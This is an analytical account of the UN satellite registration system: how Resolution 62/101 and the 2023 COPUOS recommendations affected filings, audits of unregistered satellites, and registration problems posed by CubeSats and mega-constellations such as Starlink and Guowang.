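### What the recommendations changed

The format of filings improved most. Di Pippo reported "substantial changes" by the end of 2016. Twenty-three states were using the model form, and others had kept their own templates but changed their practice. A majority gave launch times in Coordinated Universal Time and used international designators. By 2023, UNOOSA found that many governments had based their national forms on the model, and a few had simply translated it.

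The resolution clearly led to the form, because UNOOSA drew it up at the Assembly's request. It is harder to say how much of the other improvement would have happened anyway. By 2004, France had switched to international designators and was reporting moves to disposal orbits, and the European Space Agency was giving fuller descriptions of its missions. Di Pippo herself writes that the resolution drew on the best and most common existing practices, so some governments were following its recommendations before the Assembly adopted it.

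More governments also reported sales of satellites in orbit. South Korea, for example, told the UN that Korea Telecom had transferred Koreasat-2 to a company in Bermuda, and Britain reported the O3b transfer in 2025. These cases show that the procedure works when a government wants to use it, but a count of all sales in orbit would be needed to tell how often governments do.

The number of parties to the Convention that had notified the UN of a national registry rose from 16 in January 2005 to 31 at the end of 2016, still only about half of all parties. The Convention had required these notices since 1976. The resolution may have reminded some governments of this duty, but many were also writing space laws in this period as private companies entered the industry, and the figures cannot separate the two effects.

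The network of contacts that the Assembly recommended in 2007 was slow to grow. UNOOSA's 2023 study lists focal points in 55 states, but attributes about 50 new or updated contacts to the office's recent interviews, meetings and correspondence with governments. The United States, France and India are missing from the list.

Governments have also cleared up some old filings since about 2003, though often for reasons other than the Assembly's recommendations. In 2004, three years before Resolution 62/101, France re-registered under the Convention every satellite it had filed under Resolution 1721 B. UNOOSA's outreach in 2023 led states to register older satellites they had never filed, which suggests that direct contact with officials can prompt registrations that written recommendations have not.

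A late filing can lead to a satellite being registered twice, as happened with Spot-7, the French satellite sold to Azerbaijan. It had no entry until October 2015, when Azerbaijan registered it under Resolution 1721 B. France registered it under the Convention a month later, 17 months after launch. Di Pippo counted 18 other objects that two states had registered.

#### Did soft rules work?

Schrogl and Hedman considered Resolution 62/101 outstanding progress given the politics, though they expected critics to call it toothless. They argued that it gave governments a common understanding of who should act when several states launch a satellite together or when a satellite changes hands. Many countries were also drafting space laws at the time and could copy its recommendations into them. Both men had helped to produce the resolution, and Di Pippo ran the office that carried it out, so the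 most favourable assessments come from people with a stake in it. Their evidence on the format of filings is nevertheless convincing.

The case that the main gaps stayed open is at least as strong. *Registration of geostationary satellites by the United Nations* (Lala, 2008) found that about 15% of geostationary satellites launched up to the end of 2007 were unregistered. Most belonged to commercial operators or to states outside the Convention, and Lala hoped the new resolution would help. Yet the registration share for all functional objects launched since 1957 was about 91% at the end of 2016, slightly lower than at the start of 2005. Coverage might have been worse without the resolution, since many inexperienced operators had begun launching small satellites, but the resolution did not bring the "most complete registration" that the Assembly wanted.

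Officials interviewed in 2023 said filing times still varied widely. Some states outside the Convention said they could not register a satellite even under the voluntary procedure, because no international obligation required them to. Most interviewees had never heard of supplementary registries like Britain's.

The recommendations worked best where following them took a government almost no effort, as with units, time zones and a standard form. They had much less effect when a government had to accept responsibility for a satellite it did not want, or meet a deadline it could ignore. In 2007, Schrogl and Hedman warned that if states kept applying the law differently, formal amendments might become "inescapable", and would demand more courage from governments than drafting a resolution. When large constellations began to strain the register, states again chose recommendations, agreeing on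 them in 2023.

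## Counting the missing satellites, 1994 to 2018

The UN Secretariat counted unregistered satellites for its reports of 1987 and 2005, but the most persistent counter has been Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics. He published the first edition of his *Unregistered Satellites Hall of Shame* in December 1994 and the fifteenth in June 2014. In 2018 Jakhu and colleagues, including McDowell, also suggested a reason for nearly every missing registration.

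### How to audit the register

Jakhu and colleagues compiled a list of payloads independently of the filings by comparing the US tracking catalogue with published information and astronomers' observations of satellites. The catalogue alone was not enough, because it lists some secret American satellites as debris and has little information on some other countries' military satellites.

An auditor also has to read the filings in both UN series. According to Di Pippo, UNOOSA had issued 428 documents under Resolution 1721 B by the end of 2016, and the Convention's series had reached number 808 by July 2017. McDowell's edition of the register combines the two series and separates what governments filed from what he learned elsewhere.

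Most, but not all, payloads can then be matched by their international designators. In January 1995 Japan launched EXPRESS, a German satellite that circled the Earth several times and came down in Ghana. The US military never catalogued it and it never got a designator, so McDowell had to add it himself. The method also finds only satellites that somebody has seen or written about. A secret satellite that the US catalogue omitted and no amateur spotted would be missing from both lists.

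Anyone can now repeat the count. *The General Catalog of Space Objects (GCAT)* (McDowell, 2020) is a free catalogue of known artificial objects in space. McDowell updates it about once a month and aims to make it comprehensive, possibly at the expense of uniformity.

### Counts before 2018

For launches up to the end of 2010, McDowell listed 88 of 2,119 American payloads, 24 of 169 Chinese ones and 22 of 2,754 Soviet ones as unregistered. Some smaller programmes had much worse records. Israel had registered 2 of its 13 payloads and Norway none of its 6, though India had registered all 52.

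Several governments caught up while McDowell was publishing his lists. Canada and France registered all their satellites that the first edition had listed as missing, and Spain and South Korea cleared their backlogs in 1996. Germany, a major offender in the early editions, became one of the most compliant states. The timing suggests that publicity may have helped, but it doesn't show that the lists prompted any of these filings. Jakhu and colleagues credit the UN and its member states for many of the late registrations since about 2003.

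Perek made a separate count in 1998. He compared the filings with launch data from COSPAR, an international committee of space scientists, and checked his results against McDowell's list and UNOOSA's. The three agreed in most cases. Some of the differences arose because it was a matter of opinion whether a passing mention in a filing counted as registration.

Perek found that the unregistered share of payloads rose steadily, from 0.9% of those launched in 1976–1980 to 3.1%, 5.1% and 8.6% in the next three five-year periods. He called the increase alarming, but part of it was due to late registration. His list includes three French satellites, Cerise, Telecom 2C and Telecom 2D, and three Mexican ones, and all six were no longer on McDowell's list by 2014.

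His total for November 1986 to the end of 1996 is less reliable. The text gives 1,225 registered objects out of 1,297 (94.5%), which leaves 72 missing. But the annex lists 103 missing satellites for the same period, which would put the registered share at about 92%.

Perek also pointed out that a working satellite had already been in a collision while unregistered. He did not name it, but it was probably Cerise, which collided with a fragment of an old Ariane rocket in 1996.

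### The 2018 study

Jakhu and colleagues found that by July 2017 governments had registered 6,728 (94.6%) of the 7,113 payloads launched from October 1957 to the end of 2014. Of the 385 unregistered payloads, 59 dated from 2014, which the researchers attributed to slow filing. They then looked for a probable reason for each of the other 326. Of these, 114 had owners in the United States, 34 in China, and 27 in Russia or the Soviet Union.

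The reasons they printed account for only 323 satellites. Each category's figure equals the sum of its subdivisions, so three satellites apparently have no printed reason. *Unregistered Satellites*, a revised table covering launches to the end of 2016, has no such discrepancy, and its categories add up to 469. *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani, gives the same number of missing payloads as of December 2017.

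| Suspected reason | Launches to end of 2014 | Launches to end of 2016 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State thought the object out of scope | 71 | 87 | 32 American satellites that re-entered before Resolution 1721 B |
| Probably deliberate | 17 | 20 | Two Soviet space weapons tests in 1966 |
| Accidental | 71 | 140 | Everything the European Space Agency launched in 2011 and 2012 |
| Dispute or confusion over who should file | 51 | 76 | SARAL, which space agencies of different governments owned jointly |
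| State was not taking part | 55 | 66 | Vietnam, which had registered nothing |
| State files intermittently, no known reason for the gap | 22 | 17 | Seven Italian satellites |
| State is behind with its filings | 36 | 63 | Spain, which last filed in 2010 |
| **Total** | **323** | **469** | |

The two columns give only a rough before-and-after comparison, because the second includes 60 payloads launched in 2016, many of which may just have been registered late. It also includes new kinds of gap, such as 14 satellites of the European Union's Galileo navigation system. The European Space Agency acted as technical agent for them, but no one had registered them.

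The three researchers inferred the reasons and label them "suspected". Some of these inferences are well supported. For example, eleven Soviet satellites are missing from July and August 1970, and a single lost document would explain them all. McDowell thinks one was lost.

Other reasons are closer to guesses. The "deliberate" category includes six Shanghai-built payloads that China left out when it registered its older satellites, but an office in Shanghai might have failed to send in its records. Four American military satellites are listed as "accidental" with a question mark.

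A later filing can also change the reason a satellite is listed as missing. The first table lists 13 American satellites as late because the United States had not yet filed anything for launches after 2013, and 8 others as accidentally omitted because it had skipped September 2013. The revised table drops the late group and lists 21 American satellites from September and December 2013 as accidentally omitted. The 13 seem to have been reclassified because the United States had by then filed for later launches but still not for December 2013.

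The non-participation category also needs a caveat because it includes Taiwan, which has not been represented at the UN since 1971 and so cannot realistically send the Secretary-General a diplomatic note.

### Error, confusion and concealment

Probable concealment accounts for about 5% of the missing satellites in the first table, or roughly one in every 420 payloads launched. Even if the four doubtful American cases were deliberate, the share would be under 7%. The register is incomplete mostly because officials forgot satellites, disagreed about them or did not think they had to report them.

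Telstar 18 is a typical case. An American company owned the satellite, and Sea Launch, which fired rockets from a platform at sea, launched it in 2004. Russia integrated the rocket and the United States provided the launch services. Neither government mentioned the launch in its filings, so the commercial satellite went unregistered even though nobody was hiding it.

Jakhu and colleagues link most of their proposals to particular kinds of gap. Adding up their figures for launches to the end of 2014 gives a rough idea of what each proposal could achieve:

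| Proposal | Missing satellites it addresses |
|---|---|
| Help new and occasional space states with simpler procedures | 55 |
| Require registration of old satellites, including those launched before a state joined | 54 |
| Require registration of everything except fragments, and ask whether each object works | 51 |
| Settle who files when several states are involved | 51 |
| Alert states to gaps, perhaps with help from the public and outside experts | 40 |
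| Set expectations for timely filing | 36 |
| None of these | 36 |

Alerts would probably achieve the most for the least effort. A government that has forgotten a whole month of launches has no reason to resist an alert, and UNOOSA would not need new powers to send one. UNOOSA's index already showed working spacecraft that no state had registered, but officials had to check it themselves. Alerts would do much less for the 51 disputed satellites, because the governments involved knew about many of them and did not accept that they should register them.

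None of these proposals is aimed at the 17 probable concealments. For those, Jakhu and colleagues want independent detection of launches. There are two reasons to be cautious about dismissing this as too much trouble for so few cases.

First, accidental gaps make deliberate ones harder to spot. Jakhu and colleagues write that the register's flaws provide cover for a small number of abuses. A missing satellite would attract questions if the state normally registered everything, but a state that sometimes forgets a month of launches can plausibly call any omission a mistake. Reducing ordinary errors would therefore make concealment harder, even without new sensors.

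Second, a government can hide what a satellite does by registering it with a vague description of its function, so a low number of deliberate omissions does not mean that states are open about their military satellites.

### Late filings and the choice of cutoff

Jakhu and colleagues found that states that register a satellite usually do so within one to two years of launch, but about 140 registrations came ten or more years after it. At the time of the study, the latest American filing was dated seven months after the last launch it covered. Russia reported its April 2014 launches in July, and the UN published the data in November. Russia did not send the data for some missing months of 2011 until August 2014. Jakhu and colleagues considered most other states at least as bad.

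Delay has a large effect on recent years. By July 2017, the register covered 35% of the 226 payloads launched in 2015, 15% of the 221 launched in 2016, and none of the 151 launched so far in 2017. The registration share therefore depends heavily on where the count stops:

| Launches up to | Registrations up to | Payloads | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | July 2017 | 7,113 | 6,728 | 94.6% |
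| April 2016 | April 2016 | 7,413 | 6,774 | 91% |
| April 2016 | July 2017 | 7,413 | 6,812 | 92% |
| July 2017 | July 2017 | 7,711 | About 6,840 | About 89% |
| End of 2016 | December 2017 | 7,575 | 7,106 | 93.8% |

The July 2017 row adds the three recent years to the total for 2014. Depending on the cutoff, a report that day could truthfully have given the share as 89% or almost 95%. Jakhu and colleagues chose the earlier cutoff to separate satellites that states register slowly from those they may never register. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the register look more useful than it was for finding out what had been launched in the past year.

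The December 2017 row shows that some of the delay arose inside the UN. UNOOSA had just added current American, Russian and Chinese data to its database, without the documents containing the orbits. This left only 60 payloads from 2016 unregistered, and the registered share for that year rose from 15% to roughly 73% in five months. Earlier, the UN had held back two Russian documents for about a year, although some of their contents were already in its database. A low figure for a recent year can therefore mean that a government has not filed or that the UN has not yet published what it received.

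Exarchou and colleagues found that 19% of the 209 objects launched so far in 2018 were registered or being registered. China had registered 31% of its launches that year. The United States, which had launched 43% of the year's objects, had not registered any launches since June 2017.

#### Late national registries

Governments have also been late with their national registries. Jakhu and colleagues estimate that about half of the states that notified the UN of a registry did so at least four years after sending their first satellite data. Austria reported its satellite TUGSAT-1 in May 2013, set up its registry in August 2015 and told the UN about it in January 2017. Sweden gave notice of its registry in the last paragraph of a 1986 satellite filing, and UNOOSA's list of such notices does not include it.

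These delays hardly affect the registration share, because a government can report a satellite without having a formal registry. They matter more for jurisdiction, which the law bases on the state's own registry, and for checking registrations. An auditor could compare a national registry with the UN's, but few governments let outsiders see theirs. Jakhu and colleagues name Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States as having put their registries online.

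### What counts as one object, and whose it is

Counting satellites requires deciding what a satellite is. *Complications*, McDowell's notes on the difficult cases, identifies 52 debatable objects among about 6,500. They include:

- **Attached packages.** Germany's small Rubin payloads stayed bolted to spent Russian rocket stages. McDowell counts them as separate payloads, except where the stage also carried a satellite that a state had registered.
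- **Inert cargo.** He counts the Celestis packages, which carry cremated remains, and some dummy satellites, although states do not treat dummies consistently.
- **Parts that separate.** China's crewed Shenzhou spacecraft left behind orbital modules, some of which went on working alone. He includes these, but not the projectile that NASA's Deep Impact probe released, although he thinks that perhaps he should.
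- **Satellites that fail to separate.** The Soviet Union registered Kosmos 1916, 1917 and 1918 as three satellites, but they never came apart.

The International Space Station is the largest such puzzle. Of the 33 station parts in McDowell's table, states had registered 17 and left out 15, and one Russian entry was too cryptic to judge. They had registered most of the pressurised modules but hardly any of the girders that hold the station together. The United States registered two equipment carriers as a single payload. Russia built Zarya, the first module, and launched it in November 1998, but described it as under American registration, and the United States left it out. McDowell traces Zarya's eventual entry to a document that also covers a module launched in February 2010, so it was registered more than eleven years after launch.

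States have never agreed on whether to register rocket stages and debris. The Convention does not settle whether a fragment that breaks off in orbit was ever "launched". Jakhu and colleagues want states to register at least their dead rocket stages, so that nobody confuses them with dormant and possibly hostile satellites. Their count excludes rocket stages, so the 94.6% figure applies only to payloads.

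Within that limit, the definition affects the share less than the cutoff date does. Excluding all 71 satellites and packages that states considered out of scope would raise the share for launches through the end of 2014 from 94.6% to 95.5%.

Deciding which state should have registered a satellite has a bigger effect on the comparison between countries. McDowell normally assigns a satellite to its owner's country. When Britain and the Netherlands refused to register the INMARSAT and New Skies satellites, he reassigned them to the states that had launched them, which added six to France's total even though France had not changed its filings. He also moved two Latinsat satellites from Argentina to the United States after learning who owned them. France and Germany had both registered the two Symphonie satellites, so he assigned one to each to make the totals correct.

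Ownership can be unclear. In 2002 a Russian rocket left Astra 1K in the wrong orbit. The satellite was meant for the Luxembourg company SES, but depending on the contract, its manufacturer in France may still have owned it. Attributing an unregistered satellite to one country rather than another doesn't change the global registration share, but it can completely change the record of a country with few satellites.

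### Small satellites and QB50

By 2018 university teams and start-ups were launching satellites that weighed a few kilograms or less. Many were CubeSats, built from standard cubes 10 centimetres across. The Convention applies to them as it does to any other satellite. But some stay in orbit for only a few months, so if a state takes a year to register one, it has already burned up. Jakhu and colleagues also worried that some states had no procedure for entering small satellites in a national registry. In their tables, the number of small satellites that China appeared to have omitted by mistake rose from 6 for launches to the end of 2014 to 31 for launches to the end of 2016.

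Small satellites usually share a rocket, often a foreign one, with a larger satellite. Palkovitz Menashy found in *Regulating a revolution* (2019) that the launch company's state does not register these small satellites, even when no other state will. It may mention them to the UN without accepting legal responsibility for them. If the operator's state then argues that it did not procure the launch, as the Netherlands did, the satellite has no state of registry.

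Belgium took the opposite approach with QB50, a project to study the upper atmosphere with about 50 CubeSats, most of them from universities around the world. The von Karman Institute, a Belgian research centre, led the project with European Union money. Vanderhauwaert (2013), in *Some legal aspects of the QB50 Project*, explained the legal reasoning to the teams. Under Belgian law, the operator is whoever has final authority over a satellite in flight, and for QB50 that was the institute. The institute therefore needed a minister's permission, and Belgium had to supervise the satellites, register them and compensate foreign victims of any damage.

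The institute would repay the government for damage up to 10% of its own yearly budget. It would recover the money from the team whose satellite was at fault, or from all the teams if nobody could identify the satellite. Scholz (2015), in *QB50 Project Status and Ground Segment*, listed the CubeSats as Belgian satellites and said the institute was also handling a combined filing for their radio frequencies.

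Belgium filed quickly and kept its entries up to date. In a note dated 7 July 2017, published in Russian in the United Nations' *Информация, представляемая в соответствии с Конвенцией о регистрации объектов* (2017), it registered 21 satellites that had been launched 80 days earlier and since released from the space station. They included satellites from Australia, China, Israel and Taiwan. In a second note of the same date, also published by the United Nations, Belgium registered QB50 satellites launched on an Indian rocket two weeks before. It later reported that five of the satellites had re-entered, in the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 21 January 2019 from the Permanent Mission of Belgium* (2019).

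However, the first filing would not help anyone tell the satellites apart. It gives all 21 the same orbit and function, although the station had released them over ten days. It lists Belgian registration numbers but no international designators, so an auditor has to match the satellites by name.

Matching names to tracked objects was difficult even for specialists. AMSAT, an organisation of radio amateurs, reported that one member identified five CubeSats from the Indian launch by measuring how the frequency of their signals shifted as they passed. He could not separate two others, UCLSat and skCUBE, because they were too close together. An observer could be sure that both satellites were in orbit without knowing which was which. An auditor could still check whether both were registered, but the entries would be much less useful for identifying an object after a collision.

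QB50 shows that one government can register all the satellites in a multinational project if it is willing to accept liability. Most private operators could not expect the same treatment, even in Belgium. According to BELSPO's *National Register for space objects*, the Belgian register includes a satellite only if the state or its representative ordered the launch or the state at least partly funded the mission. A satellite that a Belgian start-up launched abroad entirely at its own expense would not qualify.

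Palkovitz Menashy would make the operator's home state responsible for registration and liability, even if it had no part in the launch. She argues that if a state has jurisdiction over a satellite it has licensed but nobody has registered, registration has no legal value, and if it does not, national space laws cannot fulfil their role under the Outer Space Treaty. The first claim goes too far, because registration would still give other governments a public record of whom to approach. But the proposal would remove the main excuse for leaving a small satellite unregistered, and the operator's nationality is usually easier to establish than who procured a launch.

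Exarchou and colleagues would instead use liability to encourage registration. They imagine students launching a satellite the size of a credit card, which their government considers too small to register. It hits a mapping satellite, whose owner could have avoided the collision at no cost if it had known the small satellite's orbit. They argue that failing to register should count as fault, which would make the government liable for damage in space. This would give states a strong reason to file, but a filing alone would not have let the owner avoid the collision. The register's orbital figures are not enough to locate a satellite, so the owner would also have needed tracking data.

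## Mega-constellations, 2019 to 2026

From 1957 to 2012, governments and companies launched about 150 satellites a year, according to a United Nations paper on space governance. UNOOSA (2023) reported receiving more than 2,050 registrations in 2022. Much of the growth came from mega-constellations, networks of more than 1,000 satellites that one operator runs as a single system. SpaceX began launching its Starlink internet satellites in bulk in May 2019. Starlink's *Progress 2025* reports a working fleet of over 9,000 satellites and more than 120 Starlink launches in 2025.

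The Registration Convention has no special rule for mega-constellations, so a government must report each satellite separately.

### What changes when satellites go up in batches

When a rocket carries one satellite, trackers can easily tell which new object it is. A launch for a mega-constellation releases dozens of nearly identical satellites together. The company knows them by name and trackers know them by orbit, so someone has to match the two lists before a government can put the right international designator beside each name. *Registration of large constellations and megaconstellations* (2022), a background paper by the UN Secretariat for COPUOS, says this could delay a filing by days or weeks, which is short compared with the months or years that many governments take anyway.

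Some governments register satellites without giving enough detail to match each one to a tracked object. In June 2023 China launched 41 satellites of the Jilin-1 imaging network on one rocket. Its filing, which the United Nations published in 2025, lists all 41 in the same 535 km orbit and under the designator 2023-085, without the letter that identifies an individual object. An auditor can confirm that China registered 41 satellites from that launch, but can't tell which satellite is which tracked object. Belgium's first QB50 filing had the same weakness.

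The United States registers each Starlink satellite with its own designator and orbit. This is easier for it than for other countries because its own military tracks the satellites and assigns the designators. But the orbital figures go out of date quickly. The American filing for May 2025, published by the United Nations, gives orbits as of the end of that month. By then, most of the 28 Starlink satellites launched on 2 May were about 480 km up, but two were at about 410 km, presumably still climbing. The register may always show the lower figure for those two, because reporting a new orbit is optional.

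Governments with many satellites usually file in batches, with one diplomatic note that covers a month or more of launches and lists each satellite on its own row. A single entry for a whole constellation would save far more work, but it would not fit the law. Bernhard Schmidt-Tedd, who then chaired the COPUOS working group on the space treaties, explained why in the United Nations' *Discussion paper by the Chair of the Working Group* (2022). Legal responsibility depends on the launch, and each launch of a constellation may involve different launching states. By 2021, for example, the British company OneWeb had launched satellites from French Guiana, Kazakhstan and Russia, so a single entry for its network could not have named the right launching states for every satellite. A rocket may also carry satellites that are not part of the constellation.

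Constellations also produce more re-entries to report, because operators replace old satellites. If each satellite lasted five years, a fleet of 9,000 would need about 1,800 replacements a year, and the state of registry would have about as many re-entries to report. Listing each satellite in its own row, rather than the whole batch in one entry, lets readers notice when one is missing. For example, the American list of satellites launched in May 2025 and still in orbit at the end of the month omits 2025-093S, an object from a Starlink launch on 7 May that may have come down by then.

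### The Secretariat's count

In 2021, the working group asked the Secretariat for statistics on how states were registering constellations. The Secretariat examined filings made since 2015. From 2015 through 2021, about 4,980 satellites went into Earth orbit, and 66% of them belonged to constellations of 100 satellites or more.

| Type of system | Satellites launched, 2015–2021 | Share registered |
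|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 satellites | About 2,350 | 94% |
| 100 to 1,000 satellites | About 950 | 93% |
| Smaller constellations and single satellites | About 1,690 | Not given |

The one-point difference is too small to matter, but it is surprising that the largest systems did no worse, especially since most of their satellites were very new and the register has usually been weakest on recent launches.

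In the middle row, the Secretariat left out about 100 "sprites", tiny craft that a CubeSat released in 2019. They were too small to track, stayed in orbit only briefly and were never registered. Counting them as unregistered would lower the 93% to about 84%.

The Secretariat also concluded that states treated single satellites and constellations alike, but it didn't give the share of single satellites that were registered, so readers can't check whether the registration rates were similar. Its total of "nearly 3,300" commercial satellites looks wrong. It wrote that non-governmental owners or operators had 83.7% of the 4,980 satellites and that 91.5% of those were commercial, which makes about 3,800. The "nearly 3,300" figure is the number of satellites in large constellations.

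#### Why the largest systems did well

Starlink, with 1,944 satellites, and OneWeb, with 394, made up almost all of the top row. The United States and the United Kingdom had consulted the Secretariat, started filing more often and switched to spreadsheets before a backlog could build up. According to the Secretariat, they also supplied extra information such as the operator's website, re-entry dates and the date when satellites would reach their intended orbits.

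Starlink was also legally simple. An American company launches its own satellites on its own rockets from American sites, so no other government has a reason to dispute who should register them. OneWeb was harder because its satellites were launched from other countries' territory. Britain registered them anyway, although it had refused to register INMARSAT's satellites, which were already in orbit when it licensed INMARSAT.

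The 94% therefore reflects the habits of two governments, mainly the United States. If the United States had filed nothing for Starlink, the share would have been at most about 17%. The 94% is weak evidence of how other countries would handle a mega-constellation. By then, companies had announced more than 50 constellations of over 100 satellites each.

#### What went wrong elsewhere

The Secretariat found that governments generally rely on companies to tell them about activities that need a licence. Some companies complain that licensing at home is slow or expensive and "register" their satellites in another country through a subsidiary. The second government may not know about the satellites, in which case it neither authorises nor supervises them.

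Registration can fail in a similar way when a project involves several countries. The Convention requires the launching states to agree on which of them will register a satellite, but they may never discuss it. One government may not know that its company is buying a launch, or may prefer not to raise the subject. A company may also promise that another state will take responsibility without having asked that state. The Secretariat called the result "inadvertent non-compliance" with the Convention.

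Some states kept registering their other satellites but left out those in large constellations, and others had joined the Convention but never registered anything, so ignorance does not explain every gap. The Secretariat also noted that some countries whose companies were planning large constellations did not appear to have suitable laws for supervising them.

The UN paper did not name the states at fault. This is normal for UN papers, but it made the findings less useful. McDowell's lists of unregistered satellites at least let a government see that it was included.

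### The 2023 recommendations

Governments rarely say in a filing that a satellite belongs to a constellation. Russia did so for its Glonass navigation satellites, and Nigeria for NigeriaSat-2, but the Secretariat had to identify most constellations from tracking data, regulators' records, the media and enthusiasts' websites. Schmidt-Tedd worried that a mass of separate entries would make the register less useful to the public. He suggested that a state's first filing for a constellation should describe the planned network and give a contact for emergencies, and that later filings could refer to it. The operator would also keep an up-to-date list, linked to the first filing, of its working, dead and fallen satellites.

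The working group took up these ideas in March 2023 under a new chair, Franziska Knur of Germany. Her draft of 23 March, the United Nations' *Revised draft recommendations concerning the submission of registration information on space objects* (2023), included both the link to a first filing and a statement of whether a satellite belonged to a constellation. The United Nations' *Second revised draft recommendations concerning the submission of registration information* (2023), dated a day later, omitted both. The final text appears in the United Nations report on the Legal Subcommittee's 2023 session.

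| Subject | Draft of 23 March | Draft of 24 March | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the satellite is in a constellation | State could say so | Dropped | Absent |
| Referring back to a first filing | State could do so | Dropped | Absent |
| Owner, operator and contacts | State could give them | State should consider giving them | State could consider giving them |
| Following Resolution 62/101 | Mentioned in the introduction | "Special consideration" | "Further consideration" |
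| Information published outside the formal filing | Status of the whole constellation | Updates on the satellite | Registration data on the satellite |
| UNOOSA's form | Add questions about constellations | Existing form may serve | Existing form could serve |

The final recommendations are weaker than the first draft on almost every row. They do not even recommend that states identify the constellation, which would take one word and which anyone can usually guess from a name like Starlink-33932. The published record gives no reason for dropping this. It does show that delegations disagreed about several other things, although it does not name them:

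- One thought that the broad definition of a space object made it harder to coordinate the registration of single satellites in a constellation.
- Another insisted that any new practice should fit the existing rules on liability.
- A third complained that an operator had switched on internet service in its country without a licence, and wanted the working group to discuss this.
- A fourth replied that radio services were a matter for the ITU.

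The last two were arguing about who may sell internet access, which has little to do with registration. It is more telling that the report presents the call for timely, reliable and accurate constellation data as one delegation's view, not the whole group's.

A draft report of 28 March from the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee also included a paragraph reminding states to give UNOOSA their registry contacts, which the final report left out. The draft said only that the group had "agreed the following", whereas the final report calls the points recommendations. UNOOSA's summary, *Recommendations Concerning the Submission of Registration Information*, describes them as emphasising the "systematic submission of comprehensive registration information". This description is stronger than the text supports, since most of the new items begin with "could".

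#### Whether the recommendations help

*The Recommendations of the COPUOS LSC WG 5TRE on Registering Space Objects* (Knur and Schmidt-Tedd, 2024) describes a recommendation that governments consider publishing their data while the UN processes a filing, for example on national registry websites, to bridge the gap between submission and distribution. This is sensible, but it doesn't shorten the time before a government files. China sent its data for 2023 on 30 December 2024 and UNOOSA entered them in the register the next day, so nearly all of the delay came before China filed.

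Contact details in the register could be more valuable than orbital figures. *Some Considerations on How to Improve the UN Register of Objects Launched* (Chernykh, 2023) describes how the European Space Agency moved a satellite in September 2019 to avoid Starlink 44. China's space station moved twice in 2021 to avoid Starlink satellites. The register's orbital figures do not show where a satellite is, so Chernykh overrates the register in arguing that its data help to predict such encounters. An operator facing a possible collision needs current tracking data and someone to call, and a register entry could at least provide the contact.

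Chernykh also proposes adding a "constellation" column and filter to UNOOSA's online index. This looks like the best alternative to the dropped recommendation. Governments would not need to change their filings, UNOOSA already adds unofficial information to the index, and it had to identify the constellations for the 2022 paper.

### How the United States, Britain and China file

Filing times differ greatly between the main launching countries. The difference is clear even in the table's sample of eight filings from the UN's ST/SG/SER.E series.

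| State | Launches covered | Date of note | Time from launch to filing | UN document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2024 | 7 January 2025 | 2–3 months | United Nations, 1239 |
| United States | December 2024 | 26 February 2025 | 2–3 months | United Nations, 1249 |
| United States | March and April 2025 | 4 August 2025 | 3–5 months | United Nations, 1290 |
| United States | May and June 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 3–5 months | United Nations, 1302 |
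| China | June 2016 to December 2018 | 15 July 2019 | 6 months to 3 years | United Nations, 898 |
| China | 2019 | 19 August 2020 | 8–20 months | United Nations, 948 |
| China | 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021 | 17 December 2021 | About 6 years or more for the oldest | United Nations, 1033 |
| China | 2023 | 30 December 2024 | 12–24 months | United Nations, 1237 |

The United States took longer to register satellites in mid-2025 than it had a few months earlier, partly because it began to cover two months of launches in each note to the United Nations. If it waits until the second month is over, satellites launched in the first have already been in orbit for at least a month.

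#### American filings

The note for May and June 2025 is 34 pages long, mostly tables. Each Starlink satellite has a row with its designator, name, launch date and site, orbit and function, which is always the catch-all category C. The table has no column for the operator, a contact or the constellation, so the largest filer was not using it to supply any of the extra information that the 2023 recommendations had suggested more than two years earlier.

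In the same note, the United States writes that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for everything it registers, and presents its filings as helping the treaties work. This caveat makes no practical difference for Starlink, because the launch site alone makes the United States a launching state, but it is hard to reconcile with the Convention for other satellites, since only a launching state can be the state of registry.

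Amazon's internet network, originally called Kuiper, is on the same reporting schedule. Amazon launched its first 27 production satellites from Florida on 28 April 2025, and the American note covering that month followed 98 days later. Like Starlink, the network has an American owner and American launch sites, so it should not cause disputes over which country registers it.

#### British filings

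Britain files less often than the United States but still several times a year. As of late August, UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2025) listed 13 new American filings, six British ones and one from China. OneWeb's fleet is much smaller than Starlink's, so Britain has had less to report.

#### Chinese filings

China is building two mega-constellations. Wong's *US general urges China to report space debris* reports that a rocket carrying satellites for Qianfan, or "Thousand Sails", lifted off on 6 August 2024. The first batch for the state-run Guowang network followed on 16 December, according to Exovera's *Space Segment Newsletter* (2025). The note China filed two weeks later covered only launches in 2023. It was the only Chinese filing on UNOOSA's list in late August 2025, so more than a year after the Qianfan launch, the list had no filing that could include either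 network.

This does not show that China was hiding them. Both networks are public, and China took between one and two years to register everything it reported from 2023. At that pace, data on its 2024 launches would have been due around the end of 2025. But the same delay would leave more satellites unregistered as the networks grow. If China launched 1,000 satellites a year, between 1,000 and 2,000 would be missing from the register at any time.

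The entries for two internet test satellites launched in July 2023, CSCN-A0001 and CSCN-A0002, give some idea of what a Guowang entry might contain. CSCN is another name for the company behind Guowang. China registered the satellites almost 18 months after launch. Each entry has its own designator, an orbit at 1,100 km and the function "satellite communications", and lists the owner or operator only as "China".

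The quality of the other entries varies widely. China identified Tianqi-13 as part of the Tianqi constellation, which the United States does not do for Starlink satellites. For a small school satellite, China specified that the mission included broadcasting the school song. But it gave no function for at least ten Tianmu-1 satellites, although the Convention requires one.

De Selding later reported, in *China's SatNet operator joins Starlink, Kuiper (maybe), Eutelsat OneWeb and Telesat*, that Guowang's operator would support binding international regulations requiring operators to publish their satellites' locations and manoeuvres. Guowang's operator had about 100 satellites in orbit and planned more than 12,000. Such data would do far more to prevent collisions than a register entry, but would not settle which government was responsible for a satellite.

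### The ITU's frequency register

The ITU keeps its own register, the Master International Frequency Register, which records the frequencies that governments have assigned to radio stations, including those in space. *ITU's Evolving Regulatory Regime for Satellite Registration* (Allison, 2023) compares it with the UN Register and suggests that space lawyers could learn from it.

A government starts the process years before launch by sending the ITU technical details of a planned system. The ITU checks them against its rules and publishes them so other governments can look for possible interference with their own systems. The governments concerned then negotiate. For most frequencies, earlier filings have priority. The applicant has seven years from its first filing to finish this process, pay the fees and begin using the frequencies.

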